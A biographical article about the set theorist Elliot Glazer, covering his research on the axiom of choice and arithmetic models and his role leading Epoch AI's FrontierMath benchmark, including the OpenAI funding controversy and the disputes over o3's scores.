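# Elliot Glazer: set theorist and lead mathematician of the FrontierMath benchmark

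## The Harvard doctorate and research in set theory, to 2023

Elliot Glazer is a mathematician with a Harvard doctorate in set theory, the study of infinite collections and of the axioms that underlie the rest of mathematics. Glazer is best known as the lead mathematician of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. FrontierMath was made by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that measures and forecasts AI progress. The institute began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI hired Glazer in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Before then, Glazer had completed the doctorate and written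 several papers on set theory and the logic of arithmetic.

### Choice against chance

Glazer earned a doctorate in 2023 under the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin, as recorded in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Elliot Glazer*. According to the biography attached to *FrontierMath* (2024), by Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, Glazer later worked on the foundations of proof assistants (programs that check proofs) and enjoys mathematical puzzles "in both finite and infinite settings".

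Glazer's dissertation, *Interactions Among Principles of Choice, Forcing, and Measure Theory* (2023), starts from intuitions that each seem harmless but lead to a contradiction when combined. One is that it is possible to make infinitely many arbitrary choices. Another is that nobody can reliably predict the outcome of a random experiment without relevant information.

The first intuition is based on the axiom of choice, under which one can pick an element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The axiom isn't needed for sets of whole numbers from 0 up, because "take the smallest" is a rule. There is no such general rule for arbitrary sets of real numbers, and the axiom guarantees that a selection exists without one. Set theorists write ZF for the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms without choice and ZFC for the same axioms with it. ZFC is the usual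 foundation for mathematics.

The second intuition belongs to measure theory. Lebesgue measure extends the notion of length from intervals to more complicated sets of reals, and the probability that a random point between 0 and 1 lands in a set is that set's measure. Under choice, some sets have no measure. To construct the classical example, mathematicians group together reals that differ by a rational number and use choice to select one number from each group. Countably many shifted copies of this selection, wrapped around at the ends, fill the interval from 0 to 1 without overlapping. If the selection had a measure, every copy would have the same measure, so the interval's length would be zero if that measure were zero and infinite if it were positive.

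Giving every event a probability therefore requires giving up some of the axiom of choice. The dissertation considers two principles that do this. The stronger, LM, says that every set of reals is Lebesgue measurable. The weaker says that Lebesgue measure can be extended to all sets of reals by a translation-invariant measure, one that does not change when a set is shifted. *On Regularity Properties of Sets of Reals and Inaccessible Cardinals* recounts the theorems of Robert Solovay and Saharon Shelah that tie the consistency of LM with ZF and a weak form of choice to the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove one exists.

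LM refutes many, but not all, of the paradoxes of choice. Glazer took the denials of such paradoxes as principles and worked out their consequences, including families of "small" sets of reals with closure properties that choice rules out. One well-known principle of this kind is Freiling's axiom of symmetry. If every real number is assigned a countable set of reals and two darts are thrown at the number line, the second dart has no chance of hitting the set assigned to the first number. The order of the throws should not matter, so the first dart should also miss the second number's set, and there should be two numbers neither of which lies in the other's set. In ZFC, this conclusion is equivalent to the failure of the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of reals. The dissertation characterises the axiom by the sizes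 of sets without assuming choice, then turns to stronger principles that refute even moderate forms of choice.

### The box game

*A choiceless box game paradox* (2023) analyses a puzzle whose inventor is unknown; the earliest trace Glazer found was a blog post from 2009. A team of 100 players waits outside a room that holds an infinite row of boxes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a real number inside. The players enter one at a time. Each may open as many boxes as they like, even infinitely many, but must then guess the number in a box they left shut. They close the boxes before leaving. The players can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the game starts. The team wins if at least 99 of them guess correctly.

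With the axiom of choice, the team can always win, even though the numbers are arbitrary and the open boxes carry no information about the shut ones.

The plan relies on sorting infinite sequences of reals into classes by their tails. Two sequences are tail-equivalent, and so belong to the same class, if they agree from some position onwards, which means they differ in only finitely many places. Before the game, the team picks one representative from each class and everyone memorises the list. Picking the representatives uses the axiom of choice, since nobody can write down a rule for doing it.

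Next the team divides the boxes into 100 rows, one per player. Row $p$ consists of every hundredth box, offset by $p$. Each row is an infinite sequence, so it belongs to a class and matches that class's representative from some position onwards. The first such position is $i_p$.

1. Open every box in the other 99 rows. This reveals their classes, their representatives and the positions from which they match.
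2. Let $k_p$ be the largest of those 99 positions.
3. In row $p$, open everything except the box at position $k_p$. One missing entry cannot change a tail, so the player now knows the row's class and its representative.
4. Guess that the shut box contains whatever the representative has at position $k_p$.

The guess is right whenever row $p$ matches its representative by position $k_p$, that is, whenever $i_p \le k_p$. It can be wrong only if $i_p$ is strictly larger than every other player's number, which can be true of at most one player.

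Three players are enough to see the mechanism. Suppose their rows match their representatives from positions 4, 7 and 2.

| Player | Own row matches from | Positions seen in the other rows | Guesses at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 and 2 | 7 | Correct |
| 2 | 7 | 4 and 2 | 4 | May fail |
| 3 | 2 | 4 and 7 | 7 | Correct |

Player 2 guesses at a position where the row and its representative may not agree yet, though the guess could still be right by luck. If two players had tied for the largest number, every player would have guessed correctly.

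If the numbers in the boxes are fixed and a player is drawn at random, the chance of drawing one who fails is at most 1 in 100. This does not mean that each player has a 99% chance of guessing an unknown real number. If the player is fixed and the boxes are filled at random, the set of fillings for which that player is right has no measure, so the probability of being right is undefined. Lietz and Winkel (2024), in *Infinite Hat Problems and Large Cardinals*, find the same problem in an older puzzle by Gabay and O'Connor, which Glazer treats as the box game's ancestor. In that puzzle, infinitely many people each see every hat but their own and guess its colour, and the same trick with representatives makes all but finitely many of them right. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* (2025) ranks that result with the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses choice to cut one ball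 into pieces that reassemble into two.

### How much of the paradox depends on choice

Glazer cites a 2007 blog post, "The Axiom of Choice is Wrong", about the hat puzzle. His two theorems on the box game support the title's claim but also complicate it.

The first shows that ZF alone cannot prove that the team has a winning strategy, even in a much easier version with three players and boxes that hold only bits, 0 or 1. (At most one player may fail, as before.) To prove this, Glazer works in a universe of sets where choice fails and some translation-invariant probability measure covers every subset of the unit interval. Such a universe is consistent if ZF is. Pick a real number at random and put its binary digits in the boxes. Now take any player with any strategy, and suppose the player names box $n$ and guesses a bit. The player has not looked in box $n$, so flipping its bit would not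 change the guess, only whether the guess is right. Flipping one binary digit shifts the number by a fixed amount, which leaves the measure unchanged. Right and wrong guesses are therefore equally probable:

$$\mu(\text{right}) = \mu(\text{wrong}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The "at most" allows for a player who opens every box and never guesses, which also counts as failure. Each player fails with probability at least 1/2, and expectations add even when the players' results are not independent, so the expected number of failures among three players is at least 3/2. Since this exceeds 1, some filling of the boxes makes at least two players fail, and the strategy loses. The original game is harder, so ZF cannot prove that it is winnable either. In ZFC the argument fails at its first step, because the events it considers may not have probabilities. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing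 game* reaches a similar conclusion for hats, where an upper bound of one half returns "in an appropriate sense" if the axiom of choice is rejected.

Glazer's main result is that the paradox arises even without the axiom of choice if there are enough boxes. ZF proves that the team has an explicit winning strategy when there is one box for every set of real numbers, which is more boxes than there are reals, and infinitely many players, with at most one still allowed to fail.

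The original strategy needed representatives only to give each player a second sequence to compare with their own row. In the larger room, the boxes also contain this second sequence. Glazer rearranges the boxes so that each player has a stack of rows, one labelled by each set of reals. There are more sets of reals than tail classes, so two rows in every stack must share a class. The hard part is finding such a pair by rule. The search starts with the class of the row labelled by the empty set. Once sequences are coded as real numbers, that class is itself a set of reals, so it labels another row. The classes of these two rows are merged into a new label, and the search continues in this way, through infinitely many stages if necessary. The labels grow as long as new classes keep appearing. They cannot grow forever, so eventually a class repeats, and the first repeat gives the pair.

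The players then proceed much as before. Each player opens everyone else's stacks, finds each pair and the position from which its two rows agree, and takes the largest such position, $k$. In their own stack, the player opens everything except position $k$ of each row, which is enough to identify their own pair. The player then opens position $k$ in one row of the pair and guesses that the other row has the same number there. Only a player whose two rows start to agree later than those of every other player's pair can fail. With infinitely many players there might be no largest position, so Glazer first applies the same rule to find two labels whose rows agree completely for all but finitely many players.

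The size of the room therefore matters as well as the axiom, but the minimum size is unknown. With three players and a bit in each box, Glazer shows that one box for each set of reals smaller than the whole real line is enough, but leaves open whether one box per real number would be.

Lietz and Winkel also credit Glazer with the puzzle that inspired their own paper. Three logicians each wear a hat with a real number on it and see only the other two numbers. Each writes down a finite list of reals, and all three win if at least one of them lists the number on their own hat. With two logicians and whole numbers, they can always win if each lists every number from 0 up to the one they see, because whoever wears the smaller number will have listed it. For three logicians, Lietz and Winkel's general theorem shows that a winning strategy exists exactly when the set of possible numbers has at most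 the smallest uncountable size. The reals have that size exactly when the continuum hypothesis holds. The hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted in ZFC, so the same is true of the claim that the three logicians have a winning strategy.

### Two questions from Ali Enayat

Two further papers answer questions that the logician Ali Enayat had raised, one of them with colleagues.

The first concerns arithmetic on unfamiliar spaces. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Logicians call any structure that obeys these axioms a model, and some models are uncountable. In *Topological Models of Arithmetic*, Enayat, Hamkins and Wcisło (2018) asked which spaces can carry a model whose addition and multiplication are continuous, meaning that small changes to the inputs make only small changes to the result. The ordinary whole numbers have this property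 if numbers count as close when they share many final digits, since the last digits of a sum or product depend only on the last digits of the inputs. Developing that idea, they showed that every countable model has a continuous version on the rational numbers. They also proved that the real line carries no such model. They left open whether any uncountable Polish space does. Polish spaces are a broad class with a suitable notion of distance and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point.

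Glazer's *A Topological Tennenbaum Theorem* (2023) settled the question by showing that no uncountable Polish space carries such a model. The title refers to Tennenbaum's theorem, which says that however the elements of a non-standard countable model are labelled with whole numbers, no program can compute its addition or its multiplication. Glazer's version replaces computability with continuity.

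The proof assumes that such a model exists and uses coin flips to derive a contradiction. In the simplest case, Glazer builds a sequence of the model's elements that converges to zero in the space's metric, even though each element is more than five times the last in the model's own arithmetic. Any selection of these elements, even an infinite one, then has a sum. A coin flip for each element decides which of two sums it joins. By symmetry, the first sum is larger with probability 1/2, and Glazer shows that the gap between the sums almost surely exceeds every element of the sequence. The probability that the first sum exceeds the second by more than every element is therefore also 1/2. But changing finitely many flips cannot affect whether this happens, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law its probability must be 0 or 1. The contradiction is genuine because the sets involved, unlike those in the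 box game, are regular enough to have probabilities. Glazer left open whether addition alone can be continuous in a model of the weaker arithmetic that has no multiplication.

The other paper returns to the axiom of choice. The ordinary axiom gives a separate choice function for each set of non-empty sets, while global choice gives a single function that picks an element from every non-empty set. Jensen and Solovay showed in 1965 that adding global choice to ZFC yields no new theorems about sets. The known proofs rely heavily on replacement, the axiom that replacing each member of a set with an object given by a definite rule produces a set. Zermelo's older set theory lacks replacement, and in 2006 Enayat asked whether, once ordinary choice was added to that theory, global choice would still yield no new theorems about sets.

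*Global choice is not conservative over local choice for Zermelo set theory* (2023) proves that adding global choice to Zermelo set theory with ordinary choice makes new statements about sets provable. Glazer's proof builds a model around an infinite list of countable sets that is definable but is not itself a set. Ordinary choice applies only to collections that are sets, so it provides a way to count the members of any one set on the list, but cannot select a way of counting for every set at once. Global choice can, which makes all the members together countable. Glazer's statement combines the continuum hypothesis with the existence of such a list, where the members taken together have too many subsets for a countable collection. Global choice refutes this statement, but it is true in Glazer's model, where only ordinary choice holds. The paper also shows that ZF without the axiom of union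 does not prove that any two sets have a union, by constructing a second model in which two sets have none. Greg Oman had already shown that ZFC without the axiom does prove this.

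## Joining Epoch AI and building FrontierMath, September to December 2024

Epoch AI hired Glazer in September 2024, about two months before FrontierMath's public launch. Older tests no longer separated the best AI systems. The leading models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of school and competition problems, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' launch announcement of 8 November. The version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI tested for the launch is dated 22 October, less than two months after Glazer arrived. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, so Epoch AI may have begun collecting problems before he joined.

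### Who did what

Accounts of Glazer's post give little detail about his duties. Scientific American reports only that he came to "join the new collaboration for the benchmark". David Matolcsi, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, calls him Epoch AI's "lead mathematician and the main developer of FrontierMath" in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025).

Glazer wrote the launch announcement with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director of Epoch AI who worked on the economics of computing, and Caroline Falkman Olsson, a special projects associate trained in economics and statistics. Glazer was the only mathematician of the three. Jaime Sevilla directed the institute, but the announcement does not credit Sevilla with any particular part of the benchmark. The problems came from outside contributors, including professors, IMO question writers, and Fields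 Medal winners. OpenAI paid for the work.

An Epoch AI advertisement for a different post, *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, gives some idea of what running such a project involves. It is undated, but it describes FrontierMath as "recently-announced", so it appeared after 8 November 2024. The institute wanted someone to produce about 1,000 problems, from high-school competition to graduate level, in seven months for a separate benchmark. Besiroglu would supervise the person hired, who would recruit and manage writers and reviewers, ask authors for easier or harder questions when the mix drifted from its target, check a large sample of submissions and keep the error rate down. FrontierMath also depended on outside authors and reviewers, so Glazer's job probably overlapped with this one, but the advertisement doesn't show how Epoch AI divided those tasks between Glazer and others.

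### How a problem got into the benchmark

Every problem had to be new and unpublished, because a language model may reproduce an answer from its training text without being able to solve the problem.

The problem also needed one definite answer that a computer could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. A script compares the submitted answer with the stored one. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch AI's current procedure. The model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a small Python function that must return the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer scores one point and any other answer scores zero. The model has to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

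Since only the answer counts, guessing was the main danger. The designers wanted anyone who had not done the mathematics to have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly, which ruled out yes-or-no questions and most small numbers as answers. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts. Evan Chen (2024), an IMO coordinator who wrote questions for Epoch AI, recalled in a blog post that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems that seemed open to "engineer's induction", which means working out a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues. Olli Järviniemi, a contributor, replied to Matolcsi's post that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". Järviniemi had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, admitted to not having fully taken in the requirement.

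Expert mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and promised more reviewing and larger rewards for finding mistakes. The estimate was probably much too low, since Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

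For difficulty, Glazer described three separate ratings in a Twitter thread that *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Background | The knowledge needed, from that of an advanced high-school student to specialised research |
| Creativity | The hours an expert would need to find the key ideas |
| Execution | The hours needed to compute the answer once the key ideas are in place |

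A problem can have a high rating in one category and a low rating in another. It may need obscure theory but only one idea, or familiar theory and a very long calculation. A problem that is hard for a human on the first and third ratings may be much easier for AI systems, which can draw on far more mathematics than any one person and can carry out long calculations without fatigue.

The benchmark sorted its problems into three tiers, which Scientific American describes as undergraduate, graduate and research level. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI instead describes the third tier as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and reserves "research-level" for the fourth tier, which it added in 2025.

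### The launch

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 with results for six models. Each model could write and run Python code and revise its approach based on the output. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 2% of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o about 1%, and xAI's Grok-2 Beta none. Epoch AI itself reported that no model solved more than 2%.

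The researchers warned that scores this low could not rank the models, because one more correct answer could change the order. They also warned that a model could reach a correct answer without correct reasoning. On one problem that a model solved, a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess. They argued that such guessing clearly failed on nearly all the other problems. That was a fair argument while scores stayed near zero, but it would become weaker as they rose.

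The announcement also included comments from two Fields medallists. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that, without an expert in the field, the best hope of solving them soon was a graduate student in a related area working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones the two had seen and called them "a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Both had looked at research-level problems, so their remarks apply to the harder part of the benchmark. Many readers had only these remarks and a handful of published samples to judge what a given score would mean.

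### A public example and its faulty definition

One of those samples, by Järviniemi, appears in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* as "Testing Artin's primitive root conjecture", with its difficulty marked "High".

If a prime $p$ does not divide a whole number $a$, the order of $a$ modulo $p$, written $\text{ord}_p(a)$, is the smallest positive whole number $k$ for which $a^k$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. Modulo 11, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1, so the order of 2 is 10. The powers of 3 leave 3, 9, 5, 4, 1, so the order of 3 is 5. Modulo 7, the order of 2 is 3 and the order of 3 is 6. Järviniemi's problem is, in essence, to find the share of all primes for which the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. The answer is this share multiplied by $10^7$ and rounded down, so the solver must get seven decimal places right.

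Artin's conjecture concerns the primes for which a number has the largest possible order, $p-1$. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved it assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which controls the errors in counting the relevant primes. The same method would give the share that Järviniemi wanted, but under the same assumption. To avoid that assumption, Järviniemi replaced the order with a modified version, $\text{ord}_{p,x}(a)$, that depends on a cutoff $x$. The modified order matches the true one for prime factors up to $x$ and matches $p-1$ for larger ones. For a fixed $x$, the count involves only finitely many conditions and needs no unproved hypothesis. The cutoff then grows without limit.

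An order always divides $p-1$, so in the solution the orders of 2 and 3 are written as $(p-1)/r$ and $(p-1)/s$. For $p=11$, for example, $r=1$ and $s=2$. The order of 2 is larger exactly when $r<s$, so the answer is the sum of the shares of primes for all pairs with $r<s$.

1. Chebotarev's density theorem, which says how often primes satisfy conditions of this kind, gives a formula for each pair.
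2. It is tempting to treat the conditions at different prime factors as independent. This is almost right, but needs corrections at 2 and 3. One reason is that whether 2 is a square modulo $p$ depends only on the remainder when $p$ is divided by 8.
3. The sum is infinite, so Järviniemi bounds the error from stopping at $r = 10^5$ and $x = 10^8$. It is at most $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and a C++ program does the rest.

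The answer is hard to guess because of its seven decimal places. A simple program that tests primes one by one can find the first few digits, but if the primes behaved like random draws, finding seven decimal places would require testing roughly a hundred trillion of them.

The original statement had a mistake in it. Let $S_x$ be the set of primes for which the modified order of 2 exceeds that of 3. The statement defined the share of such primes as

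$$d_x = \frac{|S_x|}{|\{p \le x : p \text{ is prime}\}|}.$$

The denominator counts primes up to $x$, but nothing limits the size of the primes in $S_x$, so the formula divides an infinite number by a finite one. Counting only the members of $S_x$ up to $x$ does not restore what Järviniemi meant. For a prime below $x$, every prime factor of $p-1$ is below $x$ too, so the modified order is just the ordinary order and the cutoff does nothing. The intended definition was

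$$d_x = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{|\{p \le t : p \in S_x\}|}{|\{p \le t : p \text{ is prime}\}|}.$$

Here $x$ stays fixed while the count runs over all primes, and only afterwards does $x$ grow.

Matolcsi, who had spotted the mistake in five minutes, reported it in March 2025, about four months after the problem went online. Matolcsi concluded that hardly any mathematicians had studied the samples closely enough to tell the public how impressive a score was, and called the problem "just non-sense as stated". Järviniemi agreed with this description of the formula but thought it too strong for the problem itself. Models had reportedly tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, so they seemed to have interpreted the problem as intended.

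Järviniemi is largely right about the mathematics. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the ordinary order and the modified one lead to the same final number, so a solver who ignored the broken formula and computed the obvious quantity would still get the stored answer. Järviniemi nonetheless agreed that the episode supported Matolcsi's point that the samples had received little scrutiny.

Other errors could do more damage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction to a different public problem, which had been misprinted. Several models had correctly answered the misprinted version, but an automatic check against the intended answer would have marked them wrong.

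### The argument over numerical answers

Matolcsi's broader objection was to the answer format. Mathematicians mostly prove things, and a benchmark that accepts only a number or a similar object may reward a different skill. Matolcsi compared FrontierMath with the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. Matolcsi argued that the main ideas in AIME problems are usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in the time allowed. A numerical problem could in principle demand as much creativity as a proof, but Matolcsi had helped select problems for competitions of this type and had found creative ones surprisingly hard to write.

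The evidence came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which did well on FrontierMath in the company's own tests. Matolcsi tried it on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for high-school students. One was to determine whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once, with jump lengths that also include every positive whole number exactly once. Five Hungarian students, four in ninth grade and one in eighth, had solved it. The model consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Järviniemi considered the problem easy and the method for solving it standard.

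This comparison was suggestive but small and informal. Matolcsi used the ordinary chat interface and made only a few attempts per problem, while OpenAI may have given the model much more time and better tools. After Glazer replied that the model was good at using longer reasoning to catch its own mistakes, Matolcsi called this "an interesting update" but kept most of the argument.

Chen had argued for numerical answers two days after the launch, while stressing that these were personal views. A good competition problem needs a creative insight, little calculation and no specialised knowledge, because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, since an AI system can run code and draw on a vast literature. When an IMO problem has an answer, that answer tends to be easy to guess but hard to prove, so the judges must read the proof.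 If the solver has a computer, the problem's author can ask for a number that nobody could find without understanding the problem well enough to write the right program. Chen called this an imperfect replacement for proof. When Epoch AI published interviews with Chen and three Fields medallists, it also acknowledged that solving the problems "is not quite the same as constructing original proofs".

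Järviniemi's problem does test real number theory, because nobody is likely to get seven correct decimal places without the density formulas and the corrections at 2 and 3. But a solver could skip the third step and still get full marks from the script by adding up terms until the digits stopped changing, without proving that the rest of the sum was negligible.

Glazer acknowledged that something like this was happening. Of the problems models had solved so far, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3, according to the thread quoted in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. Most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". The designers had tried to exclude such shortcuts, so their lead mathematician's account is stronger evidence for the objection than Matolcsi's experiments with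 school problems.

Matolcsi proposed asking for proofs instead. A model could present its solution on one page, and an experienced competition grader could mark it by the usual rules. Matolcsi accepted that this would be harder to grade and a little less objective. It would also mean paying people to read every new model's solutions, which Epoch AI's automatic check avoided.

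## OpenAI's funding, the o3 score and Glazer's statements, December 2024 to spring 2025

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems in a test OpenAI ran itself. The previous best score was 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a footnote in the revised FrontierMath paper thanked the company for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

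### The complaint and Glazer's statement

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor known as "meemi" complained on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. A summary of the affair by the user bruce on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes the contractor as having heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers and used them for "validation", which can mean checking a model's progress during development. The contractor also knew of no agreement that would stop OpenAI from training on the problems.

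Besiroglu replied with an apology, reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). He said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He also said OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions", but not a holdout set, meaning problems kept back so Epoch AI could test models independently. The two organisations had "a verbal agreement", he said, that OpenAI would not train on the material.

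At about the same time, Glazer commented on Reddit, introducing himself as Epoch's lead mathematician. The economist Paul Romer reproduces the comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Glazer confirmed that "OAI funded this and has the dataset", which had allowed OpenAI to evaluate o3 in-house. Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% claim. He wrote that it was developing a hold-out dataset so that it could test the model "without them having any prior exposure to these problems". In his personal opinion, the score was "legit (i.e., they didn't train on the dataset)" and OpenAI had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances", but Epoch AI could not vouch for the company "until our independent evaluation is complete".

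The comment therefore gave Epoch AI's position, that nobody outside OpenAI had checked the score, along with Glazer's personal guess that it was honest. He said the same on X, where he also pointed out that the holdout set did not exist yet. Besiroglu had described it in the present tense, as a set "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", so readers naturally thought Epoch AI already had one. The confusion is visible in The Decoder's article, which reports that Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private but then quotes Glazer on "the holdout set we are developing".

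### The final terms

Epoch AI set out the arrangement a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the statements.

Glazer was right that the holdout set was unfinished, but he was wrong to promise a test without "any prior exposure", because OpenAI would see the problems in advance. Either he did not know OpenAI would have this access or the two organisations agreed to it after he wrote. The set later grew slightly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, which leaves 53 problems with solutions held out.

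Epoch AI could test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore study almost the whole benchmark and run it as often as it liked.

The clarification also changed the explanation for Epoch AI's silence about the funding. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but not why many were not told of any industry sponsor. Epoch AI accepted that its communication should have been "more systematic and transparent" and promised to tell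 future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

The published accounts do not show whether Glazer helped negotiate the contract or decide what to tell contributors. He had joined only in September, and it was Besiroglu who apologised for the terms.

### Romer's criticism

Romer thought that Glazer had misjudged OpenAI. In Romer's reconstruction, Glazer assumed that liars are eventually caught and that the damage to their reputation outweighs whatever they gained. Romer argued that this holds in science, where a researcher caught lying about a result loses their career, but fails in technology markets where the winner takes everything. In those markets, a lie only has to last until the firm has an unbeatable lead, because customers who would then like to punish the firm have nowhere else to go. Glazer had trained at Harvard under the norms of science and, in Romer's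 view, wrongly expected those norms to hold in the technology industry.

Glazer did not explain in his comment why he thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie, so the argument about reputation is Romer's guess. The criticism of the conclusion is still sound. OpenAI used the FrontierMath score in its marketing, and a company selling AI models plainly gains from a score twelve times the previous record. "No incentive" was therefore too strong, though Glazer could have said that lying would be risky or out of character.

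OpenAI's incentive to lie does not show that it lied, however. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way. According to the statement that bruce quotes, OpenAI downloaded the benchmark "*long* after the training data was frozen" and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version of the model. The dates are consistent with this, since the set of 180 problems that OpenAI apparently used is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement. But nobody outside the company could check the denial.

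It also covered only o1 and o3. Glazer's statement that "they didn't train on the dataset" addressed only the most direct kind of misuse. A developer can also benefit from a benchmark by running it on many experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score, which researchers call hill-climbing. Järviniemi thought in March 2025 that OpenAI was "likely (at least indirectly)" doing this. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the materials "directly or indirectly", and whether it had used them to generate further data.

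Romer also criticized the holdout set, calling it an illusion. The 50 problems had to be solvable to be useful, Romer argued, and if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, so could OpenAI. It could even pay the people who had written them. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3.

He was right that withholding solutions does little against a company determined to cheat, since hiring people to solve 50 problems would cost OpenAI very little. But that would be deliberate cheating, and outsiders would know about it. Withholding solutions is more useful for preventing files that contain the answers from accidentally ending up in a model's training data.

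### The independent scores

Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model to the public. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives the score as about 10%. The smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%.

Epoch AI's April result might seem to support Romer, but it came from a different system from the one OpenAI announced in December. ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 in December, reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model and that users would get less computing power for each answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said on the December livestream that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation spent on each problem. Glazer later noted that the announcement had included two very different scores, one of 10% or less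 and one of at least 25%. The April result is close to the lower score.

Epoch AI, which was not involved in OpenAI's runs, listed two other possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may also have used the older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

The change of problems can't account for the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45. If the later set still included all 180 and the model failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. To score only 10%, the model itself must have been weaker, or had less computation or poorer tools.

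Romer's prediction was half right. Epoch AI did test o3 and was free to publish an unflattering score. But this was not the test Glazer had promised, which was to use the December model and problems new to OpenAI, and the 25.2% remains OpenAI's own measurement. Another reason for caution about both scores is that they come from a benchmark with many faulty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five more.

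Holdout results exist for later OpenAI models. The terms of access were stricter for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI received 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and that Epoch AI withheld the statements and solutions of the other 20.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, at least once in two runs | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
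| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better in the middle column. GPT-5.4 Pro did in Tiers 1 to 3, but Epoch AI found that neither of the model's two differences was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, a gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to be due to chance, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

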